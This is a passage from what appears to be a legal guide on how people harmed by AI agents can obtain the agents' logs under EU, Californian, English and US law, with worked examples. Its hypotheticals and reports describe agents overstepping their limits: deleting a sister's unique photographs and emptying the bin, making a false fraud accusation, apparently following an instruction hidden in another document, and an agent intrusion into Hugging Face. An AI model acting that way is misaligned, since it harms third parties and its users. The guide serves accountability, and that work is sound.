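A market surveillance authority must take a complaint into account, but Article 85 doesn't oblige it to investigate, set a deadline or share what it finds with the applicant. Article 78 requires authorities to protect trade secrets and to delete the data they have collected once they no longer need it. An authority could therefore read the complete log, fine the vendor and delete its copy without showing the applicant any of it. The applicant should tell the authority that they intend to bring a claim, but should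 not rely on the authority to keep its copy.

There may be no authority to write to. Countries had until August 2025 to notify the Commission of a single point of contact for the Act, but when the Future of Privacy Forum published its timeline in July 2026, only five (Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania) had given notice of a final one. Three more notifications awaited national approval. This should improve before 2028.

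A letter to the employer and vendor can also start the Act's reporting process. The Act treats a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights as a "serious incident" if an AI system leads to it, even indirectly. A deployer that identifies one must tell the provider and the authorities immediately. The provider must normally report it to the authorities within 15 days of learning of it and then investigate. Before reporting, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause. It is unclear whether one false entry about one applicant would count, and the Commission had not issued final guidance by July 2026. Still, a letter describing the event makes it difficult for either company to say later that it did not know.

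### California's rules

One way for a job applicant in California to ask is through the state's Consumer Privacy Act, which lets applicants request the specific pieces of personal information that a business has collected about them. The act applies only to businesses above certain thresholds for revenue or data use. In 2022 the state's attorney general advised that personal information includes conclusions the business has drawn about a person, so an agent's finding that a degree is fake should qualify. The business has 45 days to respond and can take another 45.

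The second route becomes available on 1 January 2027. From then, regulations under the same Act require a business that uses automated technology for significant decisions, including hiring, to explain, when a person asks, why it used the technology, how the technology processed their information and what the outcome was. The business has to describe the logic well enough for the person to understand how it produced a result about them.

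These rules are more specific than Article 86 about what the explanation must contain, but weaker in two ways. They apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so a business can avoid them by having someone with authority to change the decision properly review the output. A business can also leave trade secrets out of its answer, whereas under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* a European company has to let an authority or a court decide whether they can be withheld. A Californian whose request goes unanswered can complain to the state's privacy agency or attorney general, but generally can't sue under the Act, which allows private lawsuits only over certain data breaches.

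### A request for the recruitment example

The core of the applicant's letter to the employer could read:

> I am writing about my application [number], which you rejected on 10 January 2028. I want to check whether the data you hold about me are accurate and lawfully used, and to have any errors corrected. I make the following requests under Article 15 of the GDPR. (1) Please send me a complete copy, not a summary, of every entry about me in the log of the AI agent that handled my application, with times, including reasoning text, each request the agent made to another system and each answer it received, failed attempts, and all messages sent about me. (2) Please give the date, time and purpose of each occasion when the agent or a member of staff consulted my data. (3) Please name every organisation that received my data, including the agent's supplier and the company whose language model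 the agent uses. (4) Please give the source of the statement that I faked my degree, including the exact search sent to the degree register and the exact answer, even if it was empty. (5) Please explain how the system reached its result and what different information about me would have changed it. I also request this explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act, together with the system's role in your decision and the main elements of that decision. (6) Please tell me whether a person approved the rejection or the warning to the staffing agency, when, and what that person could see. If you withhold the person's name, please state their role. If you withhold anything, please identify it, give the legal ground and send me the rest.

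The applicant should include enough information to prove their identity, because an employer that reasonably doubts it can ask for more before answering. The applicant should also send shorter versions of the letter to the staffing agency and the university.

The table shows how fully each route could answer the applicant's four questions. The last column applies if the employer and applicant were in California.

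| Question | GDPR request to the employer | GDPR requests to the agency and university | AI Act, Article 86 | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was done | Yes, with the words and recipients of the warning | The warning as received; the time of the lookup | The rejection, in outline | The data held and the outcome |
| On whose instruction | Only where an instruction concerns the applicant or explains the data | No | Perhaps, if the instruction was a main element of the decision | Perhaps, as part of the logic |
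| On what information | Yes, including the register's answer | What the register released, if it recorded this | Main elements only | In general terms |
| Whether a person approved it | Probably yes, but rarely the name | No | Probably, as part of explaining the system's role | Only indirectly, since proper human review takes the case outside the rules |

The second question is the hardest to answer by these routes. A GDPR request will not cover the vendor's built-in rules or the employer's additions unless the log can't be understood without them. If the agent followed an instruction hidden in someone else's document, the request may not cover that text either, because it may not be about the applicant. The applicant would have an account of what happened, but would probably need a court order to find out who was responsible.

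### People and companies these routes do not help

These laws give an injured company very little help. Article 86, like the GDPR, covers only individuals, so Hugging Face could not have used either to demand OpenAI's transcripts. A company can complain under Article 85, which is open to "any natural or legal person", but it must have grounds to think that someone broke the AI Act. If an agent used an employee's login, that employee could perhaps ask for the entries about it. The answer would cover only that employee's data, so it would be little help in reconstructing an intrusion of more than 17,000 actions.

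An agent can also harm someone without logging any personal data about them. It may delete a shared server that holds the work of a freelancer whose name it never processed. A delivery robot may injure a passer-by and record only an obstacle. The GDPR does not require a business to identify someone just to answer their request, but the person can supply details, such as the place and exact time, that let the business find the entry. These details might match the passer-by to a sensor record, but they probably will not help the freelancer, because a command that deleted a whole server is not information about any one of its users.

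Another gap is that the GDPR, like the AI Act, exempts private individuals who run agents in their private lives. But the GDPR exemption does not cover publishing personal details to an unlimited audience. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the court held that a Swedish parish volunteer had gone beyond household activity by putting details about her colleagues on a public web page. If Scott Shambaugh and the deployer had both been in the EU, he might therefore have had a right to the log entries about him, subject to any national exemption for journalism, though he would still have had to find out where to send the request.

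If the employer does not reply, the applicant can complain to the data protection authority, which can order the employer to hand over the data and can fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The authority must keep the applicant informed, and the applicant can go to court after three months without news. But if the employer misses the 20 June deadline and the applicant complains the next morning, the AI Act's minimum retention period ends only 19 days later. J.M. made his request in May 2018, but the CJEU did not rule until June 2023, and his case then had to go back to the Finnish court.

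## Getting the records through a court in Europe

Courts in many EU countries have traditionally had narrow powers to order one side in a civil case to hand over evidence that helps the other. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, widens those powers for people who claim compensation for harm caused by a defective product. These claimants do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Software counts as a product, whether it runs on the customer's machine or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, or than the law requires.

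The directive covers products that go on the market after 8 December 2026. In May, the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date from 9 December. An agent first sold earlier can still be covered if a later update substantially modifies it. Unless product safety rules set a different test, the update must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and it must increase the risk or change the hazard. An update that lets a photo-sorting agent delete files for the first time would probably qualify.

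### Which countries have adopted it

A directive is an instruction to governments, so an injured person sues under the national law that implements it. Governments have until 9 December 2026 to pass that law, and many will probably miss the date. A survey by a law firm, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), gives the position in late summer:

| Stage | Countries |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
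| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps taken | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public movement | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

*Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that Germany's parliament has since passed its law, which takes effect on 9 December and lets courts order companies to disclose relevant information. Austria consulted on a draft until 12 November, but *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that the government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. If a country is late, its judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but that may not give them a disclosure power they didn't already have.

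### How a claimant gets disclosure under Article 9

Under Article 9, a person can request records only once they are claiming compensation in court. The article does not change national rules on earlier disclosure. The claimant must present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. This is a lower standard than proof, which is necessary because the proof is often in the log.

The court then orders the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", limited to what is necessary and proportionate. Under the preamble, courts should avoid non-specific searches. A request for one session on one evening should therefore succeed, but a request for everything a company holds about its agent would probably fail. How precisely the claimant must describe the evidence depends on national law. Claimants could struggle in a strict court, since an outsider may not know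 what the log's entries are called.

When judging what is proportionate, the court must consider everyone's legitimate interests, including those of third parties whose data may be in the log. If the log contains trade secrets, the court can limit who reads it, restrict who attends the hearing or release a redacted copy. *The New EU Product Liability Reform* (Michot and Kristensen, 2026) notes that France and Germany already have such measures, but Italy has them only for trade-secret and some competition cases and will need to extend them.

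The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, if the cost and effort are proportionate. According to the preamble, the defendant may have to create a new document by compiling or classifying evidence it already holds. A provider might therefore have to turn thousands of lines of raw log into a dated list of the files its agent deleted. The claimant should ask for the raw log as well, because the provider writes the list.

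The defendant can also seek evidence from the claimant if it shows that it needs the evidence to counter the claim. In a case about lost files, it will want the claimant's backups and the history of their devices. A claimant who has wiped an old laptop may have to explain why.

### When the court can presume a defect or a causal link under Article 10

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Article 10 makes this easier through presumptions, all of which the defendant can rebut. The directive does not list the ways of doing so, but these are the likeliest:

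| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes | How the defendant might answer |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9 | A defect | Other evidence shows that the product was safe |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect | The breach did not make this product unsafe |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | A defect | The agent did what its user asked |
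| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | A causal link | Something else caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both | The log is clear enough to prove the point either way, or the claimant's theory is unlikely |

A defendant that refuses to disclose can still win the case, because the claimant must still prove the damage and connect it to the defect. Michot and Kristensen also point out that the directive does not define a failure to disclose. National courts will have to decide whether a company has failed to disclose if it hands over a log that records every tool call but leaves out their contents.

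The presumption for excessive difficulty may matter most in cases about agents, since even a complete log may not show why the model acted as it did. The preamble lists machine learning and the need to explain an AI system's inner workings as sources of complexity. The claimant must argue that proof is excessively difficult, but doesn't have to prove the difficulty or describe how the system works. They must also show that the defect or the causal link is likely.

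Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from their draft laws, according to Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), three Reed Smith lawyers who write for companies' defence counsel. The lawyers expect claimants to sue where the threshold is lowest, and they question whether the directive allows countries to change that threshold. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the European Commission for guidance on the presumptions.

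The presumption for breaking a safety rule applies when a product lacks a logging function that the law requires. For AI systems, that mainly means high-risk systems covered by the AI Act's logging duties.

### An agent deletes a family's photographs

Suppose a man in Germany uses an agent to tidy a cloud folder that he shares with his sister. The provider first sold the agent in February 2027 and runs it on its own servers. On 3 April 2027 he tells the agent to remove duplicates. It deletes 4,100 of his sister's family photographs, none of them duplicates, and empties the folder's bin. She has no backup. A recovery firm charges her €900 and recovers about half of the photographs from an old phone.

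The sister is the injured person, her brother is the deployer, and the provider is the manufacturer. She can claim because she is a private individual and the directive covers the destruction of data that are not used for professional purposes. Data used even partly for professional purposes are excluded, so she could not claim for any pictures she had also used to advertise a business. The directive would, however, cover a damaged laptop that she used for both work and home.

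In her claim, she should set out:

- that the photographs existed and were private, using the storage service's file history and whatever survives on the phone;
- that the agent deleted them, using the storage service's activity log, which gives the time of each deletion and the app that requested it;
- why the agent was defective, namely that people can expect an agent told to remove duplicates not to destroy unique files permanently without asking;
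- that the defendant sold the agent under its own name, and when;
- her loss, meaning the €900 and any other cost of replacing the pictures.

The activity log and a statement from her brother should make the claim plausible. She can then ask the court to order disclosure of:

- the full transcript of the session, from her brother's instruction to the last deletion, with any reasoning text;
- each search, comparison and deletion the agent requested, with the file names and the results;
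- any confirmation that the agent asked for, and exactly what her brother saw on the screen;
- the provider's standing instructions and its default settings for deleting files;
- the versions of the software and model in use that day, and any later fix;
- reports from other customers of similar deletions.

The provider will most likely call the last item disproportionate. She could narrow it to the same version and the same kind of deletion.

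If the provider produces no log, the result depends on the reason:

| Provider's position | Likely result |
|---|---|
| It has the log but refuses to hand it over | The court presumes a defect. It can also presume the causal link, because lost files are typical of an agent that deletes wrongly. |
| It deleted the log on schedule before it heard of the dispute | The log is no longer at its disposal, so the presumption for refusal may not apply. She can argue that proof is now excessively difficult. |
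| It never recorded the file names | The same, because no rule requires a photo-sorting agent to keep a log. |
| The model company has part of the record | The provider may have to fetch it if its contract allows. Otherwise she needs an order against the model company. |

The directive is weakest in the case shown in the second row. A provider that deletes everything after 30 days may avoid the presumption it would face for obstructing the court. The sister has three years to sue from when she knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and the company responsible, but the log could be deleted within weeks. She should therefore send a preservation letter long before she files a claim.

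The provider may blame the brother for a vague instruction. This would not reduce its liability to her if the agent was defective, because a third party's contribution doesn't count against the injured person. It could still help the provider argue that there was no defect, particularly if the log shows that he confirmed a clear list of the files.

She may not recover much. If a free backup had existed, she might have had no financial loss. Michot and Kristensen cite the loss of irreplaceable family photographs as an example of distress that each country can choose to compensate or not. German law generally reserves such compensation for injuries to interests such as body or health, so she would probably get the €900 and nothing for the lost photographs. A provider might well pay that sum to avoid disclosing its log, and then she would never learn what happened.

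### Why the recruitment example falls outside the directive

The rejected applicant can't use these rules. The directive covers only death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of private data. Pure economic loss, such as a lost chance of a job, does not trigger liability by itself, and neither does discrimination or a privacy infringement. The agent's false entry does not count as corruption of private data because it is in an employer's files, which serve a professional purpose.

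The applicant's one possible route is a claim for personal injury, which includes medically recognised damage to psychological health. If the accusation led to diagnosed depression, the applicant could try to sue the vendor as the manufacturer. They would have to show that the agent was unsafe, and a court may well regard a wrong rejection as a different kind of failure. Michot and Kristensen mention a 2023 decision in which France's highest civil court allowed compensation for reputational damage under the old product liability rules. That decision may not help, because the new directive covers non-material loss only where it results from one of the listed kinds of damage.

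Companies, including Hugging Face, cannot claim for their own losses either. An insurer that has compensated an individual can take over that person's claim, and an organisation can sue on behalf of several injured people if the law allows it to represent them.

The claim must also be against the right business. The directive makes the manufacturer liable, and also the maker of a defective component, which probably includes the model company if its model caused the defect. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer and its authorised representative in the EU are liable too, though they might not have any logs. If the claimant can't identify any of these businesses in the EU, they can ask a distributor to name one or its own supplier. A distributor that doesn't answer within a month becomes liable itself. Nobody is liable as the manufacturer of free and open-source software supplied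 outside a commercial activity, unless a company builds it into a commercial product.

### When the deployer holds the log but the manufacturer is liable

Suppose a delivery robot injures a passer-by. The manufacturer is liable under the directive, but the delivery company that operated the robot may hold the log. Article 9 binds only the defendant, and the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. If the delivery company withholds the log, the court has no reason to presume a defect on that ground, because the manufacturer has not withheld anything.

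The passer-by should first ask whether the manufacturer can get the log. Many manufacturers can connect to their machines remotely or have a contractual right to the data. The directive does not define "at the defendant's disposal", but a court could reasonably apply the phrase to a file that the manufacturer can download at any time.

They could also sue the delivery company for negligence under national law. The company would then be a party to a lawsuit, but national procedure, not Article 9, would govern what it has to disclose on that claim.

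Under the directive, a deployer counts as the manufacturer if it develops a product for its own use, or if it substantially modifies someone else's product and puts it into service. A delivery company that built its own dispatching agent with a kit such as Anthropic's could therefore be both the right defendant and the holder of the log. Parties will probably often argue over how much a deployer must change a bought agent before it counts as the manufacturer.

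### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have closed much of this gap. It dealt with claims based on fault, such as negligence, and was not confined to the Product Liability Directive's short list of harms. Article 3 of the proposal set out rules on evidence about high-risk systems:

- A court could order a provider or a deployer to disclose evidence, even if it was not the defendant. A claimant who had already sued first had to make all proportionate attempts to get the evidence from the defendant.
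- An injured person could apply before suing, if the business had refused a direct request and the planned claim was plausible.
- The court could order the business to preserve the evidence.
- If a defendant disobeyed an order, the court would presume that it had breached the duty of care in question, unless it proved otherwise.

Under these rules, the applicant could have asked a court to make the employer and the vendor preserve the log and hand it over before any lawsuit, because recruitment is a high-risk use. The rules would not have helped with agents outside the high-risk list, including the photo-sorting agent.

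The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

The Hugging Face intrusion and other incidents involving agents revived the argument. In a European Parliament debate in October 2026, the Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI companies to the maker of a phone charger that explodes, and asked for a liability law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right group, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission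 vice-president responsible for technology, had repeatedly taken a similar view of autonomous agents at a summit in Dublin that month. In the same interview, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, said several members were concerned that the law does not fully protect people and businesses when AI companies' experiments go wrong.

Kokalari's answer is weak on access to evidence, because the AI Act gives authorities access to logs but gives the injured person only an explanation and a right to complain. Her side has a better point about timing, since much of the Act does not apply yet and nobody knows how well it will work. Reviving the 2022 text would not satisfy van Sparrentak either, because its evidence rules were tied to high-risk systems and OpenAI's agents were being tested on hacking. Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman has suggested his own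 liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks by themselves.

### National routes and English pre-action disclosure

Because the directive was withdrawn, the applicant has to rely on other claims and national procedure. They can sue the employer under the GDPR to enforce the access request and seek compensation for harm, including distress, caused by a breach of the regulation.

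*Meister* (C-415/10, 2012) may help people who suspect discrimination. Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer, applied twice to a German company, which rejected her without an interview and told her nothing about the person it hired. The CJEU held that EU law gave her no right to that information, but that refusing her any access to it could help establish a presumption of discrimination. An applicant whose foreign name the agent misspelt could argue that the employer's silence about the log should also help establish that presumption.

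National courts differ in what they can order. In Germany, a judge can order a party or a third party to produce a document that one of the parties has referred to, so the applicant must be able to identify it. French judges can order evidence to be preserved before a lawsuit begins, and they can use the same power to order disclosure. In 2023 France's highest court let a woman who suspected unequal pay obtain several male colleagues' payslips this way, with most of the personal details blacked out.

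England has a more general procedure. Under rule 31.16 of its Civil Procedure Rules, a court can order disclosure before a lawsuit if:

- the person asking and the business holding the documents are both likely to be parties to the later case;
- the business would have to disclose the documents in that case anyway;
- early disclosure is desirable to deal with the case fairly, to help settle the dispute without a lawsuit, or to save costs.

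In *Black v Sumitomo* (2001), the Court of Appeal held that "likely" means only that the applicant and the business may well end up in court against each other. The judge can still refuse the order, and the applicant normally pays the business's costs of responding. A pre-action disclosure order obtains documents from a business that the applicant already expects to sue, whereas a Norwich Pharmacal order can reveal whom to sue.

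If the recruitment example took place in England, the applicant could ask for the log before deciding whether to sue the employer for libel over the warning. They could not normally get the model company's records at that stage, because they would not expect to sue it. Once the lawsuit started, the court could order an outsider to disclose documents likely to support the applicant's case, if this was necessary to decide the case fairly or to save costs.

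The sister with the lost photographs could also see the log earlier in England than under Article 9, but she would be worse off if there was no log, because the UK's product liability rules contain no presumption like those in Article 10. It is also uncertain whether these rules treat software on its own as a product. They have not changed, though Michot and Kristensen report that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is consulting on them. Northern Ireland, however, has to implement the EU directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*, so a claimant in Belfast could rely on such a presumption.

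## Getting the records through an American lawsuit

Federal courts in the United States give plaintiffs wider access to evidence than Article 9 of the Product Liability Directive does. The federal rules apply to all kinds of civil claims, including defamation and discrimination, and companies can use them as well as individuals. Plaintiffs can also demand evidence from businesses that are not parties to the case. But a plaintiff must normally sue first, and the complaint must contain enough facts to survive an early motion to dismiss. An injured person who has never seen the log may not have those facts.

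### The steps from complaint to log

Suppose the rejected applicant lived in the United States and sued the employer in federal court. The case would normally go through these stages:

| Stage | What happens | Usual timing |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | The applicant sets out facts that make the claim plausible | Before the time limit for suing |
| Motion to dismiss | The employer argues that the claim fails even if those facts are true | 21 days after receiving the complaint, or 60 if it waives formal service |
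| Conference | Both sides discuss what evidence exists and how to exchange it | Within about ten weeks, unless the judge delays it |
| Request under Rule 34 | The applicant asks the employer for the log | The employer has 30 days to respond |
| Subpoena under Rule 45 | The applicant demands records from the vendor or the model company | The company has up to 14 days to object |
| Motion to compel | A judge decides whether the employer or the company must comply | No fixed time |

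A motion to dismiss does not automatically stop the requests, though many judges pause them until they have ruled on it. If the judge dismisses the case, the requests end too. The applicant can deliver a Rule 34 request 21 days after serving the complaint, but the employer's 30 days to respond start only at the conference. Delivering it early is still useful because the employer then knows exactly which records to preserve.

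Rule 34 requires the applicant to describe each item or category "with reasonable particularity" and lets them choose the electronic format. If the employer objects, it must state whether it is withholding anything because of the objection. The rule covers only records that already exist, so the employer does not have to write a readable summary of the log, although a European defendant might have to under Article 9. The applicant can instead require the employer to provide a witness prepared to testify about how its logging works.

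Rule 26 limits discovery to evidence that is relevant and proportionate. To judge proportionality, the court considers the importance of the issues, the amount at stake, each side's access to the information, their resources, how much the evidence would help to resolve the case, and the burden of producing it. Access strongly favours the applicant, because the employer and its suppliers have nearly all the evidence. The amount at stake may favour the employer if the claim concerns one junior job, but the applicant is requesting the records of a single session, so the burden should be small.

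An employer can also object that some records are too burdensome to retrieve. OpenAI told METR and Redwood's investigators this about the times missing from its transcripts. In court, a company would have to prove the burden, and the judge could still order it to produce the records if there were good cause.

A Rule 45 subpoena goes to a company that is not a party to the lawsuit. The applicant's lawyer can issue it without asking the judge, but must avoid imposing an undue burden. The applicant may have to pay if compliance is expensive. Disputes over the subpoena normally go to the federal court for the district where the company has to comply, which may be far from the court hearing the main case.

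The original applicant, who is in the EU, could also use Section 1782, a federal statute. It lets someone involved in a foreign lawsuit, or seriously planning one, ask an American court to order a company in its district to produce evidence for that lawsuit. The applicant could sue the employer at home and ask a court in San Francisco for the model company's records. The judge has discretion to refuse, and the order would be useless if the records had already been deleted.

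### Writing a complaint without the log

In *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), the US Supreme Court held that a plaintiff who offers only conclusions is not entitled to discovery, the American term for disclosure. The facts in the complaint must make it plausible that the defendant is liable.

How hard this is depends on the claim. For defamation, the applicant can quote the warning the staffing agency received. For discrimination, the applicant would need facts suggesting that the agent treated people like them worse, and those facts are probably in the logs of other applications. A negligence claim against the vendor is harder still, because the applicant has not seen the vendor's instructions to the agent and can only guess what was wrong with them.

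Plaintiffs can allege some facts "on information and belief", meaning they believe the facts but cannot yet prove them. In *Soo Park v. Thompson* (2017), the Ninth Circuit accepted allegations of this kind where the defendant held the relevant facts and the rest of the complaint made the inference plausible. The applicant could therefore plead that the agent searched the register under a misspelt name, if they could show that their degree was genuine and that the register listed it correctly.

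Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, which sells recruitment software, shows how an outsider can support a claim without the company's records. A judge dismissed his first complaint in January 2024. In the amended version, he described applying for a job at 12:55 a.m. and receiving a rejection at 1:50 a.m. The judge agreed that the timing supported an inference that software had made the decision, and let part of the case proceed. Mobley needed only his own emails to show the timing, but they would not have revealed why the software rejected him.

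A few states let people request evidence before they sue. In Texas, a judge can order a witness to testify so that someone can investigate a possible claim. New York allows early disclosure to help someone write a complaint, but generally not to help them find out whether they have a case. The federal procedure is for preserving evidence that might otherwise be lost, and judges usually don't let people use it to look for a claim.

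### Who has "possession, custody, or control" of the log

Rule 34 covers records in a party's "possession, custody, or control". A party can control a record that sits on someone else's server, but federal courts disagree about what control means. ComplexDiscovery describes three tests identified by the Sedona Conference, a legal research group that publishes guidance on electronic evidence. Some courts ask whether the party has a legal right to obtain the record on demand. Others use the same test but also require the party to tell its opponent about relevant records that an outsider holds. A third group asks whether the party could get the record in practice.

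Suppose a traveller's agent cancels a stranger's ticket and the stranger sues the traveller. For simplicity, assume the model company also runs the agent's app. The traveller can download a history of the session from the app, while the company keeps internal records such as service logs and abuse alerts.

| Test | Traveller's exportable history | Model company's internal records |
|---|---|---|
| Legal right | Under the traveller's control | Outside it, unless a contract or law gives the traveller a right to them |
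| Legal right plus notice | Under the traveller's control | Outside it, but the traveller must tell the stranger who has them |
| Practical ability | Under the traveller's control | Probably outside it for a consumer; perhaps not for a large customer whose requests the company usually grants |

The Sedona Conference favours the legal-right test and counts the Ninth Circuit among the courts that use it, but warns that judges apply the tests inconsistently even within one circuit. Federal courts in New York commonly use the practical-ability test. A deployer might therefore have to get a vendor's log for a lawsuit in New York but not for one in California.

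In a court that defines control as the legal right to obtain documents, the contract between the vendor and the employer that deployed the agent may decide whether the employer controls the session logs. If the contract lets the employer export them, the employer controls them and must produce them. The applicant should ask for the contract in the first set of requests. A right of access under privacy law, such as California's, could also give a user control over records that the export button doesn't provide, though a judge may not accept this argument.

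These tests pose little obstacle if the model company is a defendant, because it possesses its own internal records. Plaintiffs therefore have a reason to sue the company, but they still need a plausible claim against it. After *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the user may be the more obvious defendant, in which case the model company, which has the fullest log, would not be a party to the lawsuit.

### The Stored Communications Act and the consent exception

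The Stored Communications Act may also give a company grounds to refuse a subpoena. This 1986 federal law generally bars companies that provide communication or remote computing services to the public from disclosing the contents of their customers' stored communications. The Act's listed exceptions do not include civil subpoenas.

The usual solution is to get consent to disclosure from the sender or recipient of a message or, for some remote computing services, from the customer. A judge can pressure a defendant to consent. In *Negro v. Superior Court* (2014), a California appeals court held that consent given under another court's order was still valid, and that Google had to obey a subpoena for the emails. The applicant could therefore ask the judge to order the employer to consent, and then serve a subpoena on the vendor.

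The bar applies only to contents, meaning the substance of a communication. A company can give a private litigant other records, such as a customer's name or the time of a message, so the litigant can use a subpoena to identify an unknown deployer.

The Act was written for services such as email, and it is unsettled how far it covers agent logs. This is how it would probably apply to each part of the record:

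| Record | Holder | Does the Act block disclosure? |
|---|---|---|
| Log on the deployer's own servers | Deployer | Generally not, because the deployer is not providing a service to the public |
| Log on a hosted system | Vendor | Perhaps, but the deployer can probably consent |
| Prompts and responses in service logs | Model company | Unsettled |
| Text of an email the agent sent | Mail provider | Yes, unless the sender or recipient consents |
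| Times, tool names and error codes | Any of them | Probably not, if they do not reveal the substance of a communication |

ComplexDiscovery adds that courts may have to decide record by record whether an agent's operator is a provider covered by the Act.

A plaintiff has two good arguments that the Act does not protect prompts sent to a model company. The first is that the company is the intended recipient of the prompt, so it can consent to disclosure. The second is that the company uses the data itself, and the Act protects data held by a remote computing service only if the service has no authority to access the contents for other purposes. A California appeals court held in 2024 that the Act did not protect messages that Snap and Meta could access for their own business purposes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), in *Snap Inc. v. Superior Court of San Diego County*, urged the state's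 Supreme Court to reject that reasoning, so a lawyer should check whether the ruling still stands before relying on it.

If that reasoning survives, it probably helps most with consumer chatbots, whose operators often use conversations to train models. It may help less against a model company that has promised a business customer to do nothing with the customer's data except process it.

### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

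A judge considered the Act in December 2026, in lawsuits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. ChatGPT had been answering a user, not acting as an agent, but the plaintiffs had the same difficulty as a person injured by an agent because the evidence was in someone else's account.

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 after its systems flagged conversations about gun violence, but it had not told the police. She opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

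*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that the families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in April. On 2 September, people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed thirty more complaints in federal court in San Francisco. They accused OpenAI of failing to alert the police and of aiding and abetting the shooting. British Columbia filed its own lawsuit on 21 September.

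OpenAI had refused the province's request for the shooter's chat records, according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026), so the province had to use other sources. Its complaint alleged that OpenAI's leaders had overruled safety staff who wanted to contact the police. For this it cited whistleblowers who had spoken to *The Wall Street Journal*, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). One of the September complaints alleged "on information and belief" that the decision came from the executive responsible for public relations or someone who reported to him. OpenAI called this false. The plaintiffs would need the company's internal messages to settle the point, because the shooter's conversations could not show who had discussed them afterwards.

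The plaintiffs got the conversations during the autumn. *Mother Jones*, an American magazine, published extracts in September and November, citing unnamed sources. The plaintiffs then quoted the conversations in amended complaints and other court papers, and British Columbia and related public bodies attached the complete logs as an exhibit. By 3 December, requests to seal this material had been pending for more than a month, so the plaintiffs probably had the logs within about six weeks of the province's lawsuit. Press reports of the ruling do not cover how the plaintiffs got the logs.

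OpenAI was meanwhile trying to move the cases to Canada. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) summarises the company's argument that many of the witnesses and much of the evidence on causation were in British Columbia, where a California court could not subpoena them. This is fair for police, medical and school records, but OpenAI's headquarters are in San Francisco, and the province replied that the decision not to contact the police was made in the United States.

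In Canada, OpenAI was also challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reported in October that the company had asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order.

### Judge Corley's ruling of 3 December 2026

OpenAI and Altman asked the court in California to keep the conversations sealed. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley required them to show specific, compelling reasons that outweighed the public's interest in access to court records. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports how she answered each of their grounds:

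| OpenAI's ground for sealing | Judge Corley's answer |
|---|---|
| The Canadian police were still investigating | Neither the police nor the province had asked for sealing, and the province opposed it |
| British Columbia's privacy law | The reference was vague, and nobody in the province had asserted a privacy interest in more than a month |
| The Stored Communications Act | OpenAI had not shown that the Act applied to ChatGPT |

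Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) adds that, on the last ground, OpenAI had also failed to show that it could not itself consent to disclosure. The judge decided only that OpenAI had not proved that the Act covers chatbots, and a company with a better-prepared argument might persuade another court that it does.

She also objected to sealing everything when the press had already published many of the conversations. She allowed redactions of detailed guidance on making explosives or other weapons, and of references to third parties, whom the plaintiffs described as living people. She refused the plaintiffs' request to redact possible sexual content, because ChatGPT's responses to a user who identified herself as a minor were a central issue in the case.

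The judge ordered the plaintiffs to file the redacted papers publicly on 8 December. *Here's what to know about revelations in latest Tumbler Ridge court documents* (Owen, 2026) described their contents the same day. The complete logs stayed sealed while the two sides discussed a narrower proposal.

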